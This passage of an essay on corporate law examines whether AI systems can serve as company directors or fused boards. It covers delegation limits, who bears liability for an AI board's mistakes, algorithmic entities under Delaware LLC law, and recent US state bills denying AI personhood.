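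If a UK company declared an AI its sole director despite these rules, it would have no director. Under section 156, the government could order it to appoint one by a deadline of one to three months, and failing to comply is an offence. If the AI had joined a human board instead, its vote would not count. Section 161 would not validate the vote, because it protects the acts of "a person acting as a director" when a defect in the appointment is discovered afterwards. The AI is not a person, and nobody could claim to have discovered only afterwards that it was a machine.

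### What a board may delegate to an AI

A company that cannot appoint an AI as a director may still want to delegate decisions to it. Directors delegate all the time, because no board could approve every purchase. Neither statutes nor courts had dealt with delegation to AI when Möslein wrote, so he reasoned from the rules on delegating to people.

The UK's Model Articles, the default internal rules for companies, let directors delegate their powers to "such person or committee" as they think fit. Read literally, this wording excludes machines. Möslein argues for a broader reading, because the provision exists to let companies organise their management efficiently. His reading seems sensible for routine decisions, since companies were using software to reorder stock long before its legal status became a concern, and it would be odd if each order needed a human delegate.

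Boards cannot delegate some decisions to anyone. In *Dairy Containers v NZI Bank*, a 1995 New Zealand case, the judge said that directors can delegate a great deal but "cannot delegate the management function itself". A court applying Delaware law said that directors cannot delegate duties "which lie at the heart of the management of the corporation". Swiss law is more specific, and requires the board itself to set strategic goals, choose the means of achieving them, and check whether the company is pursuing them. California's section 300, in Justia's *2005 California Corporations Code Sections 300-318* (2005), allows a board to delegate day-to-day operations to "a management company or other person", but the board keeps ultimate direction.

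A board could therefore let an AI approve supplier invoices up to a fixed amount, but not let it decide whether to sell the main business. In Delaware, a board committee can exercise most of the board's powers, but only directors can be members, so a board cannot get round section 141(b) by putting an AI on a committee.

Directors must also supervise whatever they delegate. The leading English case followed the collapse of Barings, a bank ruined by the hidden losses of one trader whose superiors had not supervised him properly. The court held that directors may trust their delegates to a reasonable extent but must still supervise them. Möslein infers that directors must choose an AI system carefully, decide which tasks to give it, and understand in general terms how it works, though not every detail of its code.

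He also suggests that humans should double-check any decision the AI makes. If that means every decision, it would remove most of the reason for delegating. His other comparison, to algorithmic trading, is more workable. German law requires firms that trade this way to keep their systems resilient, set limits on trades and prevent erroneous orders. A board could supervise an AI similarly, by limiting what it can spend and checking a sample of its decisions.

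### Why advice from an AI is lawful

The eligibility rules determine who can be a director and vote. They do not restrict what directors read before voting, so a board can ask an AI to analyse a takeover or argue against the chief executive's plan. The directors must then reach their own decision. A director who approved the AI's recommendation without reading it would have trouble showing the "reasonable inquiry" that California requires.

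Advice from an AI may give directors less protection than advice from a person. Delaware's section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, on reports from its officers, employees and board committees, or on an outside expert whom the company chose with reasonable care. The outside expert must be a "person", and officers and employees, in the ordinary sense of those words, are also people. A director who relies directly on a chatbot's answer may therefore not be protected by the section. If the finance director uses the same chatbot, checks the result and presents it as a report, the protection is much more likely to apply.

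UK law can treat someone whose instructions the directors habitually follow as a "shadow director", with some of a director's liabilities. A shadow director, like a director, has to be a person, so an AI does not acquire this role even if the board always follows its advice. A court would be more likely to look at whoever controlled the system.

Möslein also considers whether directors might one day have a duty to use AI. Directors must already inform themselves before they decide. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, a Delaware case, the court found directors in breach because they had prepared badly, without ruling on whether their decision was bad. Möslein thought a duty to consult AI would be hard to establish at the time because the systems were expensive, took a lot of work to adapt to a particular company, and did not always predict better than people. He expected the duty to develop as more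 companies used AI. The systems are much cheaper now, but courts generally let directors decide how much information is enough, and a board that prepares thoroughly without AI is probably still safe.

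## The reforms an AI director would need

Company law needs no change for an AI that only advises human directors, but it would need several for the kind of company Petrin eventually expects. In his account, AI first takes over individual tasks and the board shrinks. Later, a single system, the fused board, replaces the remaining directors. Its developers would build in the different roles and viewpoints that a good board gets from having several members.

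The same system would then take over the executives' work, which Petrin calls fused management. Companies separate the board from management partly because directors have little time and partly to keep agency costs down. An AI has no other job, so it could both set the strategy and run the business from day to day. If it has no interests of its own, it also needs much less monitoring. Shareholders would keep some control. Petrin suggests in a footnote that they could choose the system and later switch to another, or to one that takes more or less risk.

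The natural person rule forbids a board with no human members. Petrin expects lawmakers to remove the rule, presumably because companies will press for fused boards. But a company could get much of the benefit without reform by appointing one human director who reads the AI's proposals and nearly always approves them. This would stop working if the AI's decisions became too fast or too complicated for one person to check, since that person would still owe the duty of care. The pressure for reform may therefore come from people who no longer want to serve as that director.

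Petrin predicts more than he recommends. In 2019 he said his paper did not take a "normative stance", and he has not urged any legislature to repeal the natural person rule.

He also expects AI to change what companies aim for. Software needs more exact targets than a human board does, and he thinks it could pursue several at once, so maximising shareholders' wealth may become obsolete as a company's only goal. Somebody would still have to choose the targets. Bruner (2020), in *Distributed Ledgers, Artificial Intelligence and the Purpose of the Corporation*, argues that such choices need an idea of corporate purpose from outside the technology.

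### Would an AI really lower agency costs?

The case for merging the board with management depends on agency costs falling. Petrin cites Luca Enriques and Dirk Zetzsche for the opposite view, that technology may increase them. They describe a "tech nirvana fallacy", the habit of comparing an ideal machine with real, flawed humans. On this view, AI only changes who has the conflict of interest, because people select and control real systems and their interests may conflict with the company's.

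Suppose a majority shareholder picks the AI and chooses settings that favour deals with another business they own. The AI has no selfish motive and follows its instructions perfectly. The minority shareholders still lose money, and there is no independent director to object.

Petrin gives another reason for doubt in the second half of his 2024 article, where he discusses companies that rent AI from outside providers. Such a company has "little to no control" over the provider's algorithms, and the provider can impose worse terms because switching is slow and expensive. Petrin does not apply this to fused boards, but a company that rented its whole board would be in an especially weak position. I expect shareholders would want someone independent to watch the provider, which is roughly what boards do now.

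### Who would pay for a bad decision?

Suppose a fused board buys a competitor for £100 million. The AI overlooks a lawsuit disclosed in the papers, and the business turns out to be worth only £40 million. If human directors had failed to read the papers, the company could have sued them for the £60 million it lost, although such claims are hard to win. Petrin describes three things the law might do when there is no human to sue.

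Lawmakers could abolish managers' liability. The company would then bear the whole £60 million, so the loss would in practice fall on its shareholders, and also on its creditors if it became insolvent. Petrin finds abolition plausible because successful claims against managers are already rare in many countries. The developer would still have some reason to be careful, since shareholders could switch to a rival system. But they would have to notice the problem first, and they might not if the system's decisions were only slightly poor, even over ten years.

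Alternatively, the company could sue the AI. The AI would need legal personality, or an existing type of company to house it, and it would need money. If it held £10 million, the company could recover at most that, and its shareholders would absorb the other £50 million. If the company had provided the £10 million, it would be suing to get its own money back. If the developer had provided it, the scheme would in effect cap the developer's liability. Damages deter human directors because people want to keep their savings, but an AI might not care about its balance, so the people deterred would be whoever funded or insured it.

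Petrin's third option is similar to product liability: the company sues those who designed, programmed or sold the system. The company would have to show that the system was defective or fell short of standards set in advance. The AI's failure to notice a lawsuit in the papers looks like a defect, so the developer might owe the full £60 million. If the AI had read everything but misjudged demand, there would probably be no defect, and the shareholders would bear the loss, much as they do when careful human directors make a mistake.

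This approach puts the cost on whoever is best able to fix the software, and in 2019 Petrin thought it "arguably more likely" than the alternatives. In 2024 he listed the three options without ranking them. The approach would need new law, because product liability mostly covers injuries and damaged property, not losses from bad investments. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, covers software but compensates only natural persons. Lawmakers would also have to stop developers from excluding liability in their contracts.

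The developer's liability could also be more than it can pay. If 500 companies used the same system and each lost £60 million through the same fault, the developer would owe £30 billion. It might go bankrupt before paying, which would leave most of the loss with the shareholders after all.

### Algorithmic entities

A fused board would still answer to shareholders, but Petrin also discusses algorithmic entities, which have no continuing human owner or manager. They could rent out cloud storage or run a gambling site, and the algorithm would decide how to spend the profits. Petrin relies mainly on Lynn LoPucki's article *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), which builds on earlier work by Shawn Bayern, and reports two ways to create such an entity in Delaware.

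In the first, a person forms an LLC, names an algorithm as its manager in the operating agreement, and withdraws. Petrin correctly says that Delaware does not require continuing human membership, since a company can be a member. But under section 18-801 of Delaware's LLC Act, an LLC with no members dissolves unless a new member joins within 90 days or another period set in the agreement. To avoid this, a founder could try setting a period of 500 years, or could make two LLCs each other's only member.

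The Act also defines a manager as a "person", and an algorithm is not one. The founder would do better to give the algorithm no title and have the agreement require the LLC to follow its decisions, which is closer to Bayern's original idea.

The second method uses two corporations with no shareholders and no boards, each of which manages the other. It relies on section 141(a), which may allow a corporation to have no directors, in which case section 141(b) would not apply. But each corporation can act only through the other, so the chain never reaches anyone with the legal authority to make decisions. The algorithm makes them in practice but lacks that authority. Delaware's attorney general can also ask a court to revoke a corporation's charter for abuse of its powers.

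Matthew Scherer, whose 2018 article on the legal status of autonomous systems Petrin cites, rejected Bayern's claim that LLC law already offers AI something equivalent to personhood. A court would probably look hard for a reason to agree with him. But an entity could do business for years before anyone took it to court, especially if nobody knew an algorithm controlled it.

This is much of what worries LoPucki. He argues that algorithmic entities will do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human to punish is an advantage. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, and an entity can avoid one country's rules by moving to another. In March 2025 the US Treasury made such entities harder to detect by exempting American companies from a requirement to report their owners.

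Petrin accepts that an algorithmic entity might support charitable causes, but he thinks harm is more likely and notes that such entities would be hard to find, deter or punish. These concerns help explain why he wants legal reform to be restrictive as well as enabling. The two aims partly conflict, because repealing the natural person rule to allow fused boards would also remove an obstacle to companies without humans. A legislature could address this conflict by allowing an AI board only where identifiable humans own the company and can dismiss the AI.

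### Proposals short of a fused board

Other scholars have proposed smaller changes. In 2014, Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson suggested that a company should be able to hire another firm, which they called a board service provider, to act as its board, much as it hires an auditor. The provider would supply the staff and expertise and be liable for its decisions. They were trying to fix part-time, poorly informed human boards, but the idea suits AI well because the provider could use AI for most of its work and would already have legal personality and, ideally, enough money to pay damages.

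A 2021 proposal to relax India's natural person rule uses board service providers for this purpose. This approach is attractive because India would not have to decide whether an AI can be a person. But the law would need to require providers to have capital or insurance, because a provider with few assets would be no better than a penniless AI.

Rhee would go further and make AI systems legal persons that could manage businesses. He argues that this could create more value than using AI as a tool, but he would limit it to private firms that are not corporations, because corporations can do more damage. This limit fits current US law, which already lets legal persons manage LLCs and partnerships. It is less reassuring as a safeguard, because Bayern and LoPucki think an algorithm could take over an LLC.

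In a 2022 article on AI boards and Delaware, Christopher Bruner doubted that the state would accept non-human directors even if the technology improved quickly. Delaware's courts apply the duty of loyalty case by case and look closely at directors' motives and good faith, which is hard to do with a machine. He thought it more plausible that the law would one day require boards to use AI to monitor their companies' legal compliance.

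The clearest opposition comes from Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025), he tells lawmakers to tighten "the existing human constraints" on companies that use AI, not relax them. He compares AI with asbestos, opioids and leaded gasoline, which companies sold at a profit without paying for all the harm they caused.

Petrin's three options deal with losses to the company, but Strine is mainly concerned with harm to outsiders. At least at first, he would make a company strictly liable when its AI injures someone, so the victim would not have to prove that anyone was careless. If the AI belonged to an LLC with no human fiduciaries, courts would look up the chain of ownership until they found humans and enough money to pay the victim. Individual investors would pay if the company at the top could not.

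Strine's rule would remove much of the benefit of using an algorithmic entity to avoid liability, as long as the entity still had an owner who could be found. An entity whose founder had truly withdrawn would have no owner, so the rule would also require a ban on ownerless companies. Investors would oppose the rule too, and Petrin notes the general resistance to making shareholders liable. Strine still recommends that directors use AI to test their preliminary decisions, provided that humans make the final ones.

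Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, also reject Rhee's approach. They argue that personhood for frontier AI systems would be "both unjustified and disastrous", and their recommendations include control by natural persons.

### What lawmakers are doing

US states have so far moved in the opposite direction to Petrin's prediction. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws against AI personhood between 2022 and 2024, and at least nine states have passed or considered such laws.

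Tennessee joined them in April 2026. According to FastDemocracy, which tracks legislation, lawmakers voted 93 to 2 and 26 to 6 for a law that excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. The Tennessee House Republican Caucus, in *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), cited companies that had appointed robots as chief executives among the reasons for the bill. The law makes little difference to boards, because every state already required directors to be human. It matters more for roles open to any "person", such as managing an LLC.

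The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar an AI from serving as "any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any legal entity, and would make such an appointment void. That would rule out both Rhee's compromise and Petrin's fused board.

The bill would also settle which of Petrin's liability options applies, though its drafters probably did not have his work in mind. Under the bill, an AI could not be held liable. The owner or user would be responsible for harm, and developers could be liable for defects. In the £60 million takeover, the company would count as the AI's owner, so it would bear its own loss unless it could prove a defect.

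Ohio probably won't pass House Bill 469 in 2026. The bill was introduced on 23 September 2025 (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*), and the legislature's page lists three committee hearings, the last in November 2025 (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 469*). Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported on 9 November 2026 that legislators were unlikely to pass any AI regulation before their December deadline. Even if the bill passed, it might not bind companies formed elsewhere, because US courts normally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about its management.

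Other states have similar bills. A 2025 Missouri bill would also have barred AI from being an officer, director or manager, according to a summary by the state's House of Representatives. Oklahoma's House passed a ban on AI personhood by 94 to 2 in March 2026, and JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reported in April that a Senate committee had approved it. The bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, said in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood* that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reported in September that a planned Kentucky bill would also prevent people from using AI as a shield from criminal liability.

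The Regulatory Review objects that these laws have no expiry date and no way to take account of new science, and suggests requiring legislators to renew them after ten years. That seems sensible for claims about consciousness, which several of the bills also make. Renewal is less important for rules on company office, since a legislature can decide who may be a director without knowing whether AI has experiences, and can change the rules later.

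Delaware has been more willing to experiment. In a 2025 resolution, it directed its AI commission to design a "sandbox", a supervised scheme for trying out AI agents, with corporate governance as one possible use. The resolution did not change section 141(b), so an AI in the sandbox could assist a board but could not serve as a director.

The UK's Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, published a discussion paper on AI in July 2025. It raised legal personality for AI as one possible answer to cases in which nobody is liable for the harm a system causes, but did not recommend it. If Parliament took up the idea, it would have to consider company law at the same time, because section 155 would no longer keep AI systems off UK boards.
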